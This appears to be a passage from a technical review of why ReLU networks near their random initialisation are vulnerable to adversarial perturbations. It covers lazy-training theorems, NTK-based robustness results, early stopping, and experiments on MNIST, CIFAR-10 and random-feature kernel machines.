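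Their timings are from 2018 and involve small networks, so they don't show how large a network verifiers can handle in 2026. The worst-case difficulty has been proved, so it still applies. Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a network is also NP-hard, as Dirksen and colleagues note in their survey of such methods, so researchers compute upper bounds instead. LipSDP does this in polynomial time by semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation over matrices. It still needs a lot of computation for large networks, and its developers have since proposed a version that scales better.

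## Theory for networks whose weights stay near their random start

The fragility theorems so far apply to networks with freshly drawn weights. Training changes the weights, which can flip a neuron even when the input stays the same, so flip counts are also useful for studying training. In a very wide network, few neurons flip this way, because the network can fit its training data with only a tiny change to each neuron's weights. Researchers call this lazy training.

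### Small weight changes, few flips

Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, study the two-layer ReLU network with fixed output coefficients $a_\ell=\pm1$, so only the first layer learns. Their inputs have length 1 and their weights have variance 1, so the weighted inputs are the same as before. They define the lazy regime as the set of networks in which no weight vector has moved more than $C/\sqrt k$ from its random start, for some constant $C$.

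Each weighted input then changes by at most $C/\sqrt k$. About half of the $k$ neurons are on, and each passes on its change divided by $\sqrt k$, so the output can change by up to $C/2$. With $k = 10{,}000$ and $C = 2$, no weighted input changes by more than 0.02, but the output can change by 1, roughly enough to fit a label of $+1$ or $-1$.

A neuron can flip only if its weighted input started within $C/\sqrt k$ of zero. By the earlier estimate for hyperplanes near a point, this has probability at most $0.8\,C/\sqrt k$, so the expected number of neurons that could flip is at most

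$$k\cdot\frac{0.8\,C}{\sqrt k} = 0.8\,C\sqrt k .$$

For $C = 1$, this is 80 neurons out of 10,000, or 800 out of a million.

Weight changes, unlike input changes, can differ from neuron to neuron, so all 80 neurons could flip together. But the list of neurons that could flip depends only on the starting weights, so a single count covers every possible result of training, without a grid over the weights.

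Lemma 4.3 of Wang and colleagues bounds the number by $C\sqrt k+\sqrt{k\log(1/\gamma)/2}$ with probability at least $1-\gamma$. For $k=10{,}000$, $C=1$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, the bound is about 252. The binomial distribution gives about 100.

### Why few flips make training predictable

Suppose a training step raises the output at one input. How much does it change the output at another input, at angle $\theta$ to the first? Only neurons that are on at both inputs carry the change across. By the angle rule their share is $(1-\theta/\pi)/2$, so for inputs of length 1 the effect is proportional to

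$$K(\theta) = \cos\theta\;\frac{1-\theta/\pi}{2}.$$

This function is the neural tangent kernel (NTK) of the first layer. If at most a fraction of order $1/\sqrt k$ of the neurons flip, the kernel hardly changes during training, and the network learns almost exactly like a linear model with fixed features.

Earlier proofs that gradient descent makes very wide networks fit their training data, such as Simon Du and co-authors' 2018 proof, depend on this. While the kernel stays near its starting value, the training error shrinks exponentially, so the weights move only a limited distance in total. If the network is wide enough, this movement flips too few neurons to change the kernel much, so the error keeps shrinking. Wang and colleagues took the idea of counting these flips from this literature and used it to study attacks.

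### A theorem for every way of training

Theorem 3.1 of Wang and colleagues extends the two-layer result of Bubeck and colleagues from random networks to the whole lazy regime. It applies to any fixed input and assumes that

$$\max\{d^{2.4},\,C_3\log(1/\gamma)\}\;\le\; k\;\le\; C_4\exp(d^{0.24}),$$

where $C_3$ and $C_4$ do not depend on $d$ or $k$. With probability at least $1-\gamma$ over the starting weights, one gradient step reverses the output's sign in every network in the lazy regime. With inputs of length $\sqrt d$, the step has length of order 1, as in a random network.

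These widths exist only in very high dimensions. If both constants are 1, $d^{2.4}$ exceeds $\exp(d^{0.24})$ until $d$ reaches about 3 million.

The proof again needs bounds on the output, the gradient and the gradient's change. Lazy training adds at most $C$ to the bound on the output. It changes the gradient in two ways, by moving the weight vectors of active neurons and by flipping neurons near their threshold. In the running example, with $d = 3{,}072$ and $k = 10{,}000$, the two effects together change the gradient by at most about 0.11 for $C = 1$ and 0.52 for $C = 10$. The gradient starts with a length of 0.71, so it cannot vanish in either case. (These figures are calculations for typical starting weights and do not come from the paper.)

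One step of the printed proof needs repair because it treats the flips as independent of the part of each weight vector perpendicular to $x$, although training can favour flips for weight vectors whose perpendicular parts line up. The figures above allow for this alignment, which adds a term of order $C/\sqrt d$ to the gradient's change. The term becomes negligible as $d$ grows.

The gradient's change along the attack is harder to bound because the weights and the input both move. Training can change whether a neuron switches on or off between $x$ and $x+\delta$ only if the weight change flipped that neuron at $x$ or at $x+\delta$. The gradient difference in the trained network is therefore the difference in the starting network, which Bubeck and colleagues had already bounded, plus corrections for the flips at each end and for the movement of the weight vectors.

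Bounding the flips at $x+\delta$ again requires a grid. Wang and colleagues show that, around each grid point, fewer than $44\max(1,C)\sqrt k$ neurons could flip under a tiny further move of the input or an allowed weight change. The corresponding bound in the proof for random networks is $4d$. For the new bound to hold at every grid point, $\sqrt k$ must exceed the logarithm of the number of grid points, which is of order $d\log(dk)$. So $k$ must be somewhat larger than $d^2$, and in high dimension $d^{2.4}$ is enough.

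### Error rates and adversarial training

Corollary 3.2 applies the theorem to the robust error, which is the share of inputs for which some allowed perturbation leads to a wrong answer. For any distribution of inputs on the sphere, Wang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-10\gamma$ over the starting weights, every network in the lazy regime has a robust error of at least 0.9. This holds for any labels, because if the network's answer at $x$ is right, the attack makes it wrong, and if it is already wrong, no attack is necessary.

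To prove the corollary, call an input resistant if at least one lazy network withstands the attack there. Each input is resistant with probability at most $\gamma$, so the expected share of resistant inputs is at most $\gamma$. By Markov's inequality, this share exceeds 0.1 with probability at most $10\gamma$. (The printed proof takes a supremum over the networks where it needs an infimum, but the theorem covers all the networks at once, so the argument still works.)

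These results hold for any training method that keeps the weights in the lazy regime, including adversarial training, in which the network learns from perturbed inputs. Even someone who knew the test input and searched the whole regime for a robust network would usually fail, provided the input does not depend on the starting weights.

The theorem also holds for the whole cone of networks that can be rescaled into the lazy regime, because multiplying all first-layer weights of a ReLU network by the same positive number multiplies its output by that number and leaves the sign unchanged. This includes networks whose weights have doubled in size, but it doesn't allow for more learning, since the weights must still point in almost the same direction as at the start.

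Because lazy training hardly changes the gradient, an attacker could compute the attack direction from the starting weights. *Adversarial Noises Are Linearly Separable for (Nearly) Random Neural Networks* proves that, for two-layer networks at or near their random start, a linear classifier can separate one-step perturbations labelled with the class of the input they attack. We can explain this with the universal direction $v$ from the two-layer case. The gradient has a positive component along $v$ at almost every input, so attacks on positive outputs point away from $v$ and attacks on negative outputs point towards it.

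### How much a lazy network can learn

The theorem treats $C$ as a constant while $d$ grows. Whether this is realistic depends on the data. Suppose $n$ training inputs are nearly perpendicular to one another and their labels are unrelated. The kernel is then about 1/2 between an input and itself and nearly 0 between different inputs, so each example needs its own weight change. A neuron that is on at half of the examples has to add up $n/2$ perpendicular changes of length $2/\sqrt k$, which gives

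$$C \approx \sqrt{2n}.$$

For 400 such examples, $C$ is about 28. The theorem covers this kind of data only if $n$ is much smaller than $d$. If a wide margin separates the classes, a constant $C$ can be enough for any number of examples.

A larger $C$ also makes the attack longer. The output can reach about $C/2$ while the gradient's length stays near 0.7, so the attacker may need a step of about $0.7\,C$. For $C = 10$ and $d = 3{,}072$, this is 13% of the input's length. To resist moves of a fixed share of the input's length, $C$ would have to grow like $\sqrt d$, which the theorem doesn't allow. (This estimate and the one for $\sqrt{2n}$ follow from the kernel and are not in the paper.)

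### The dispute over robust networks near the start

*Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Ruiqi Gao and co-authors, 2019) proves that adversarial training can reach the most robust parameters in a small neighbourhood of the starting weights, according to the summary in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (Hou, Peng and Yang, 2026). This could seem to contradict Wang and colleagues, who find no robust network there.

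Wang and colleagues reply that Gao and co-authors assume a robust classifier exists in the NTK setting, and suggest that this assumption may be false. The 2019 theorem by Gao and co-authors shows only that adversarial training comes close to the lowest robust loss among networks near the random start. If all of those networks are fragile, the best one is fragile too. Wang and colleagues add that the theorem bounds the robust error only on the training data.

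They set aside some differences between the two papers as "potentially unimportant", including smooth activations and tied weights in the last layer. But an example shows that the starting weights can matter a great deal.

Give the network pairs of neurons that start with the same weights but have opposite output coefficients. This is called mirror initialisation. Each pair cancels, so both the output and its gradient start at zero everywhere. Now choose a unit vector $u$. Move the weights of every neuron with coefficient $+1$ by $C/\sqrt k$ along $u$, and those of its partner by the same amount in the opposite direction. For inputs of length 1 and widths much larger than $d$, the output becomes approximately

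$$f(x) \approx \frac C2\,(u\cdot x).$$

This network is in the lazy regime. If one class lies near $u$ and the other near $-u$, an attacker has to move an input by almost its whole length to change the sign.

With ordinary random weights, the same change adds $C(u\cdot x)/2$ to the random function the network computed at the start. When inputs are scaled to length $\sqrt d$, the learned part has a gradient of length $C/(2\sqrt d)$, or $0.009\,C$ for $d = 3{,}072$. The random part still has a gradient of length 0.71, which the attacker can use.

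So the theorem of Wang and colleagues depends on the random function that a lazy network starts with and never unlearns. Without it, robust networks can exist near the start, at least for well-separated classes. If the tied weights in the work of Gao and co-authors cancel the starting output in this way, the difference is important after all, and their assumption can hold. (The example is not in either paper.)

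### Early stopping and interpolation

Hou and colleagues do use mirror initialisation, in networks with at least two hidden layers. They study regression, where each label is the value of an unknown function $f^*$ plus random noise. Their inputs lie in the cube $[0,1]^d$, and they measure the adversarial risk of a learned function $\hat f$ by

$$R_A = \mathbb E\Big[\sup_{\|x'-X\|\le r}\big|\hat f(x')-f^*(X)\big|^2\Big],$$

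the average worst squared error when an attacker can move the test input $X$ by up to $r$ within the cube.

They first determine the smallest risk that any method can guarantee with $n$ training examples. It depends on the smoothness $s$ of $f^*$, which is roughly the number of derivatives that have a finite average square. Up to constants, the optimal risk is

$$r^{2\min(1,s)} + n^{-2s/(2s+d)} .$$

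The first term is unavoidable, because the function $f^*$ itself can change over a distance $r$. The second is the usual statistical error from noisy data.

In the limit of infinite width, a formula gives the network's predictions after any training time $t$. Let $\mathbf K$ be the matrix of kernel values between the training inputs, $\mathbf K_x$ the vector of kernel values between $x$ and the training inputs, and $Y$ the vector of labels. Then

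$$\hat f_t(x) = \mathbf K_x^{\top}\,\mathbf K^{-1}\big(I-e^{-t\mathbf K/n}\big)\,Y .$$

By time $t$, the network has learned a fraction $1-e^{-t\lambda/n}$ of the component of the labels along an eigenvector of $\mathbf K$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$. It first learns the components with large eigenvalues, which vary smoothly with the input. The components with small eigenvalues, which contain most of the noise, take much longer.

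Hou and colleagues prove that stopping training at $t = n^{(d+1)/(2s+d)}$ gives the optimal rate for adversarial risk whenever $s > d/2$, without training on adversarial examples. A sufficiently wide finite network achieves the same rate, but the bound on its distance from the infinite-width limit shrinks with the width $k$ only as $k^{-1/12}$, up to a logarithmic factor, so halving the bound requires a network about 4,000 times as wide.

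Tsilivis and Kempe reach a similar conclusion for image classifiers in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?* (2022). They split the kernel's predictions into features, one for each eigenvalue, and report that the robust features mostly have the largest eigenvalues, so the network learns them early. They also compute attacks from the kernel, without access to the trained weights, and find that these attacks fool wide networks in the lazy regime.

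If training continues until the network fits every label exactly, the adversarial risk no longer shrinks. An attacker can move a test input to whichever training input within distance $r$ has the largest label noise, where the network reproduces that noise in full. With 500 training inputs in range and noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the largest error is about $3\sigma$. The number of training inputs in range grows like $nr^d$, and the square of the largest Gaussian error among them grows like the logarithm of that number. Hou and colleagues therefore show that the adversarial risk is at least a constant times $\log(nr^d)$ whenever $nr^d$ tends to infinity.

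The argument uses only the fact that the function passes through the noisy labels, so it applies to any method that fits them exactly, even a kernel designed by Moritz Haas and co-authors. That kernel fits each noisy label with a narrow spike, and its ordinary error still tends to zero. The same bound also holds before the network finishes training, once $t$ exceeds $n^{1+6/d}$.

The bound grows only logarithmically, so increasing $nr^d$ from 100 to 10,000 doubles it. In their simulations, the adversarial risk first fell and then rose with training time, but it rose steeply only in one dimension and levelled off in the higher-dimensional tests. Adversarial training may not prevent the later rise. Hou and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Shaopeng Fu and Di Wang that prolonged adversarial training makes wide networks less robust.

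### Whether the two results conflict

Wang and colleagues find that every lazily trained network is fragile, but Hou and colleagues find that such a network is as robust as possible if training stops early. Their assumptions differ in several ways.

| | Wang and colleagues | Hou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Input dimension | grows | fixed |
| Starting output | random, of order 1 | zero everywhere |
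| Task | classification | regression |
| Perturbation | about $1/\sqrt d$ of the input's length | any $r$, usually shrinking as $n$ grows |
| Weight change | at most $C/\sqrt k$ per neuron, with $C$ constant | whatever training produces |

The difference between regression and classification does not explain the disagreement. Suppose that $|f^*(X)|$ is always at least $m$ and its sign gives the correct class. An attacker can then produce a wrong sign only by causing an error of at least $m$, which is possible for at most a fraction $R_A/m^2$ of inputs, so a small adversarial risk also guarantees a robust classifier.

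The starting output matters much more. In the infinite-width limit, the kernel limits how fast the learned part of a two-layer network can change. If no weight vector moves more than $C/\sqrt k$, turning the input by a small angle $\theta$ changes the learned part by at most about

$$C\sqrt{\theta/\pi}.$$

This follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and is not in the papers. In the running example, a step of length 1 turns the input by 0.018 radians and changes the learned part by at most $0.08\,C$, while the learned part can be as large as $C/2$. A network whose output starts at zero and reaches that size resists a step of this length. With an ordinary random start, the bound still holds for the learned part, but the random part leaves the network open to attack.

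The dimension also determines what counts as a small perturbation. At $d = 10$, a perturbation $1/\sqrt d$ times as long as the input is 32% of the input's length, and few people would expect a classifier to withstand that. The guarantee of Hou and colleagues is informative only for small $r$, and its constants depend on $d$ in an unspecified way. At $d = 3{,}072$, it requires $f^*$ to have more than 1,536 derivatives.

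The result on interpolation is also most relevant in low dimensions. For inputs spread evenly over the cube, with $d = 10$ and $r = 0.1$, it takes about 4 billion training examples for a test input to have an average of one neighbour within distance $r$.

So the theorems are compatible. Hou and colleagues leave open what happens when the dimension grows with the number of examples, where starting with zero output is not always enough for robustness. An example is a wide two-layer network with mirror initialisation that fits the $n$ nearly perpendicular training inputs considered earlier, with their unrelated labels $y_i=\pm1$. If the inputs have length 1, the network's gradient at a training input is approximately half the sum of $y_ix_i$ over the other examples, and its length is about $\sqrt n/2$. The output at that input is $\pm1$, so moving the input by about $2/\sqrt n$ reverses the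 output's sign.

For 400 examples, this is 10% of the input's length. The nearest example with the opposite label is about 1.4 input lengths away, so a much more robust classifier exists. The fragility comes from fitting many unrelated examples with one nearly linear function, and the random start plays no part in it. (This calculation is also not in the papers.)

### When the weights move further

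Networks can also be fragile outside the lazy regime. In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022), Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir prove that gradient flow is biased towards non-robust two-layer ReLU networks, even in settings where a robust network would also fit the training data. Wang and colleagues contrast this result with their own theorem, which holds for any training algorithm but only when the weights stay near their random start.

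Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi consider data in a low-dimensional subspace, the case mentioned earlier in which moving inputs in one direction perpendicular to the subspace can flip every label. The gradient of the loss with respect to a first-layer weight vector is a weighted sum of training inputs, so it lies in the subspace. Gradient descent therefore leaves the part of the weight vector perpendicular to the subspace at its random starting value, so the starting weights matter however long training lasts.

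This also makes the perpendicular part of the network's input gradient easy to calculate. The training inputs have no component off the subspace, so the random values there have no influence on training or on which neurons are on at a data point. If the data span $p$ dimensions, the output coefficients are $\pm1$ and half the neurons are on, the perpendicular part of the gradient has length

$$0.71\sqrt{1-p/d},$$

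just as in a random network.

Training can still make the attacker take a longer step by making the outputs larger. If the output at a data point grows to 10 and $p$ is much smaller than $d$, the attacker needs a perpendicular step of about 14, a quarter of the input's length at $d = 3{,}072$. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every training step, would gradually remove the random perpendicular part, which would also remove this kind of attack.

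## Experiments on random, slightly trained and fully trained networks

Most of the fragility theorems apply only in very high dimensions or leave their constants unspecified, so we need simulations and tests on trained networks to learn how networks of ordinary size behave.

### Simulations of random networks

Bubeck and colleagues tested their two-layer theorem by simulation. For each input dimension $d$ and width $k$, they drew 100 random networks and tried 100 random inputs of length $\sqrt d$ on each. For every input, they searched for the smallest $\eta$ at which the step $\eta\nabla f(x)$ reverses the output's sign, and stopped if $|\eta|$ reached 20.

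With one hidden layer, the search succeeded in all 10,000 cases once $d$ and $k$ were above 50. The average $\eta$ and the average gradient length stayed roughly constant as $d$ and $k$ varied, at widths of up to a million. This agrees with the theory, in which neither depends on the size of the network. The distribution of $|f(x)|/\|\nabla f(x)\|$ found earlier implies that $\eta$ should average about 1.1 and that the largest of 10,000 values should be about 5.5, so the cap of 20 should hardly ever matter in a large network.

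In a small network, however, the cap is very loose, because it limits $\eta$ rather than the distance. The gradient has length 0.71, so the search allowed steps of length 14, while an input with 50 coordinates has length 7. The 100% success rate at $d=50$ therefore means only that the sign changes somewhere along the gradient line, which is weaker than saying that a small perturbation changes it. The typical step at that dimension should be about 10% of the input's length. The 10,000 cases also come from only 100 networks, so even with no failures, up to 3% of networks could be exceptions (at 95% confidence).

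Bubeck and colleagues repeated the test with two to six hidden layers, all of width $k$. They could again reverse every sign in large enough networks, but the $d$ and $k$ needed seemed to grow with depth. The infinite-width estimate for deep networks gives the same trend. With six hidden layers, it predicts that a single gradient step fails for roughly one input in ten at $d=50$, and that $d$ has to reach a few hundred before nearly all of 10,000 signs change.

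### Training that stays near the random start

Wang and colleagues trained two-layer ReLU networks to tell the digit 0 from the digit 1 on MNIST, using 12,665 training images and 2,115 test images. They shrank the images to vary the input dimension from 25 to 784 and used widths of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. To keep the networks in the lazy regime, they stopped training as soon as any neuron's weight vector had moved more than $C/\sqrt k$ from its initial value, with $C$ between 10 and 40. Every network still had a test error below 1%.

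They then measured the shortest gradient step that reversed the network's answer on each test image, averaging over five runs. The step's length relative to the input's fell roughly like $1/\sqrt d$, as their theorem predicts. Larger values of $C$ required longer steps. The widths and dimensions in these tests are far outside the range the theorem covers, so the pattern seems to hold more widely than they proved.

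A second set of tests used adversarial training. Wang and colleagues scaled the inputs to length 1 and trained on perturbations found by projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many gradient steps and moves the result back into the allowed range after each one. After every training step, they also checked how far each weight vector was from its starting value and, if it was beyond a fixed distance, moved it back within that distance. They also used PGD for the attacks at test time.

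With 1,000 neurons and $C=10$, the networks withstood perturbations shorter than about $5/\sqrt d$, but slightly longer ones reduced their robust accuracy to zero. For inputs of length $\sqrt d$, this threshold is 5. The earlier estimate for a lazy network, $0.7\,C$, gives 7, which is reasonably close for a rough calculation.

A distance of 5 is small relative to the input at $d=784$, where it is 18% of the input's length, but not at $d=25$, where it equals the input's length. The low-dimensional tests therefore support the $1/\sqrt d$ rule but do not show that those networks are fragile in any useful sense.

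Wang and colleagues consider the simple task an advantage. Their theorem gives a perturbation size that is enough for any dataset, so they expected a smaller one to be enough for images of zeros and ones. One could just as well expect the opposite, because the two digits look so different that a good classifier should withstand larger changes. Even on that view, the experiment is informative because networks with almost perfect accuracy on an easy task were still vulnerable to attack.

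### How far the weights must move to gain robustness

In the last of these tests, Wang and colleagues fixed the dimension at 784 and the perturbation at 0.2 times the input's length, and varied the width and the distance the weights could move. When the limit on that distance fell below about $25/\sqrt k$, robust accuracy quickly dropped to zero. With a limit just above this value, adversarial training produced networks that withstood PGD completely.

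This is still a tiny movement. At a width of 10,000, the threshold is 0.25, and each weight vector starts with a length of about 28, so moving it by less than 1% is enough. But such small movements can flip many neurons. About 2,000 of the 10,000 neurons start with a weighted input within 0.25 of zero, so they could flip. At a width of 1,000 the threshold is 0.79, and about 570 of the 1,000 neurons could flip. (These counts are calculated from the Gaussian distribution. Wang and colleagues did not measure them.)

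The recovery is consistent with the theorem, which keeps $C$ fixed while $d$ grows. When $d=784$, the value $C=25$ is nearly $\sqrt d$, the order at which the earlier estimate allows robustness. But the recovery limits what we can conclude from the theorem about real training, because a network can stay within 1% of its starting weights, which most people would call close, and still be outside the range where fragility is unavoidable.

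It would help to know how the number 25 depends on the dimension $d$. If it grows like $\sqrt d$, as the kernel calculation suggests, the lazy regime is fragile over a wider range in higher dimensions. If it stays at 25, even a very large network could become robust after a slight movement. The test used only one value of $d$, so it can't show which is the case.

The two thresholds are also hard to reconcile. At $d=784$, networks with $C=10$ withstood perturbations of up to about 0.18, but withstanding 0.2 required $C=25$. If robustness grew in proportion to $C$, $C \approx 11$ would have been enough. Both thresholds are approximate, and training against larger perturbations may be harder, so the exact constants deserve little weight.

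### Ordinary training

In a small experiment, Daniely and Schacham trained networks to distinguish odd from even MNIST digits, without limiting how far the weights could move. The networks had depth 2 to 8 and 100 neurons in every hidden layer. They scaled the images to length 28, the square root of 784, and used gradient descent to look for adversarial examples for 1,000 of them. For most of these images they found one a few units away, where one unit is 3.6% of the image's length.

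The median step that fools a random two-layer network is 0.67, so these trained networks were several times harder to fool, but the distance was still of order 1. Early measurements by Szegedy and colleagues agree with this. Their average change of 0.058 per pixel is about 5 in the same units, assuming an unscaled MNIST image has a typical length of 9.4.

The experiment tests the theorem only loosely. The theorem requires random weights and shrinking widths, but the weights here are no longer random and the widths don't shrink after the first hidden layer. All the images have dimension 784, so the results can't show whether the distance stays constant as $d$ grows or just happens to be a few units at that dimension.

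None of these experiments measures how many neurons flip between an image and its adversarial version. If the first layer's weights were still random, the angle rule would give about 3 to 6 flips among 100 neurons for a fixed move of 3 to 5 units. Training changes the weights and the attacker chooses the direction of the move, so the true number could be quite different. The line-tracing algorithm of Sotoudeh and Thakur comes closest to providing this count. Running it on networks of different widths, with and without adversarial training, would directly measure the flips that the theory can calculate only for random weights.

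### The shape of decision boundaries

Another way to test near-linearity is to measure the curvature of the decision boundary, the surface where a classifier's answer changes. This surface should be almost flat near an input where the network is almost linear. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured the boundary's distance from 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 test images and its curvature near them, mainly in residual networks, which use skip connections.

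For each image, they first searched for the nearest point on the boundary. They then searched for the nearest boundary point in a direction perpendicular to the first, then in a direction perpendicular to both, and so on for up to 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly. In the ordinarily trained network, even the perturbation in the fiftieth direction was hard to see. In the adversarially trained network, perturbations became noticeable around the twentieth direction.

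To check the space between these directions, they sampled 100 random combinations of them and found that the boundary was usually close there too. They conclude that adversarial examples are not isolated, which contradicts the proposal by Szegedy and colleagues that they lie in "pockets". However, the average distances may be somewhat too low because they include only boundary points with valid pixel values. At least 40% of the sampled directions reached such a point in the ordinary network, and at least 60% did in the adversarially trained one. The missing directions probably include many where the boundary is far away.

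The 50 directions are also hard to reconcile with a nearly linear network. The shortest path to a flat boundary meets it at right angles, and any direction perpendicular to that path runs parallel to the boundary. A linear classifier with ten classes has at most nine boundaries around an image, so this search would find at most nine directions. Finding 50 nearby boundary points in perpendicular directions means that the boundary bends substantially or that further parts of it lie close by. Paiton and colleagues do not make this comparison. So a trained network can be close enough to linear for a gradient attack to work even if, unlike a wide random network, it is not linear throughout the surrounding region.

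Adversarial training moved the boundary further away and made it flatter. Near-linearity explains why one step is enough to cross the boundary but not why that step is short, since a linear function can have any adversarial distance. Adversarial training can increase this distance by shortening the gradient relative to the output.

Paiton and colleagues found that the training method affected distance and curvature far more than the architecture or the test accuracy did. They leave activations such as ReLU to future work. In a ReLU network, the boundary consists of flat pieces and bends only where neurons flip, so its overall curvature would measure the combined effect of the flips.

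### Whether wider networks are more robust

In random two-layer networks, theory and simulation agree that width makes no difference to the gradient attack. Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about the effect of width in trained networks. *Robustness in deep learning* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) lists two theoretical papers from 2021 that found wider networks less robust under lazy training, and two others from that year that argued robustness requires many parameters.

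Their own analysis concerns random perturbations, not worst-case ones. They take the average change in the output, to first order, when the input moves to a random point in a small ball. For a ReLU network with one output, $L$ weight matrices, width $k$ and a common choice of starting weights, they prove that this average, divided by the ball's radius, is at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac{L^3k}{d}}\;e^{-k/L^3}+\frac{1}{\sqrt d}.$$

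As the width grows, the first term rises and then falls, leaving the constant $1/\sqrt d$. Zhu and colleagues conclude that extra width harms average robustness in narrow networks and helps it in wide ones. The turning point is at $k=L^3/2$, which is about 62 neurons per layer for five weight matrices but 62,500 for fifty. By this formula, extra width helps a shallow network of ordinary size but can still harm a very deep one. But the formula is only an upper bound, so the true average need not rise and fall in the same way. An attacker can also change the output about $\sqrt d$ times as much as a random move of the same length, so robustness to random moves is weak evidence of robustness to attacks.

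*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. A kernel machine classifies an input by comparing it with every training input, using a fixed measure of similarity called a kernel. A random-feature classifier approximates such a machine with less computation. It is a two-layer network whose first-layer weights keep their random starting values, so training changes only the output weights. In this paper, each neuron computes a smooth wave instead of a ReLU, so no neuron flips.

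They trained these classifiers on three sets of small greyscale images (clothing, Japanese characters and handwritten digits), with 10,000 to 60,000 random features and ten random seeds. For the Gaussian kernel, where the similarity of $x$ and $z$ is $e^{-\|x-z\|^2/2\sigma^2}$ for some length scale $\sigma$, robustness was low with few features and increased steadily as they added more. With enough features, these classifiers were often more robust than ordinary fully connected and convolutional networks.

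A possible explanation, which the paper does not test, is that a finite set of random features reproduces the kernel with a random error. This error is a random function that an attacker can exploit, much like the initial output that remains in a lazy network after training. The error shrinks as the number of features grows.

### The challenge to earlier theory

Yadav and colleagues argue that their results cast doubt on Hassani and Javanmard's theorem that too many random features harm robustness. They suggest that the theorem overstates the harm because it assumes that the features are spread evenly in all directions.

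The conflict may be smaller than it looks. Hassani and Javanmard analyse adversarial training for regression, in a limit where the input dimension, the number of features and the number of examples grow together. Yadav and colleagues used ordinary training, for classification. Each of their three image sets has 60,000 training images. If they used all of these, their ten-class tests never had more features than examples, and so hardly reached the overparameterized range. Their two-class tests did reach it, with 20,000 features for about 12,000 images, but compared only two feature counts. The experiments show that the theorem's conclusion doesn't extend to every random-feature model, but they don't show that the theorem is wrong in its own setting.

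The results for kernel machines without random features also vary widely. The table gives accuracies on the Japanese characters when each pixel may change by up to 40/255, five times the limit used in adversarial training.

| Model | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Gaussian kernel, logistic loss | 73.4% |
| Convolutional network, adversarially trained | 28.0% |
| Fully connected network, adversarially trained | 20.1% |
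| Gaussian kernel, hinge loss | 16.2% |
| Gaussian kernel, squared loss | 12.5% |

The same type of kernel ranked both first and last for robustness, depending on the loss function and the settings chosen with it, so a kernel alone doesn't make a classifier robust. The most robust version also tended to be less accurate on unchanged images.

### When gradient attacks overstate robustness

All these robustness figures depend on the attack, and an attack may fail simply because the gradient was misleading. In an early example recalled by Bubeck and colleagues, networks trained on one-step attacks were fairly robust to such attacks, but Madry and co-authors showed in 2018 that attacks with several steps still fooled them.

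Yadav and colleagues found that random-feature classifiers for the Laplacian kernel, in which similarity falls exponentially with distance, seemed robust to PGD. Some stayed highly accurate even when the allowed perturbation was very large. This is a warning sign that the attack is failing, because a large enough perturbation can turn any image into one of another class.

They therefore used a second attack that doesn't need the gradient. It repeatedly shifts all the pixels by small random amounts and uses the resulting changes in the loss to estimate a useful direction. This attack reduced the Laplacian classifiers' accuracy well below the level PGD had reached. It was weaker than PGD on the Gaussian classifiers, so there was no sign that misleading gradients had weakened PGD there.

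The difference probably comes from the random weights. The weights for the Laplacian kernel follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few values are enormous. The output of a neuron with a very large weight vector oscillates many times over a short distance, so its slope at the input poorly predicts its value a small step away. Such a classifier is far from linear at the scale of the attack, so a gradient step fails, even though adversarial examples may be close by.

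The same caution applies to the networks of Wang and colleagues that withstood PGD completely, because the experiment included neither a gradient-free attack nor a certificate. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that their main attacks were designed for neural networks and may overstate the robustness of kernel machines, but they think this is unlikely because the functions are smooth.
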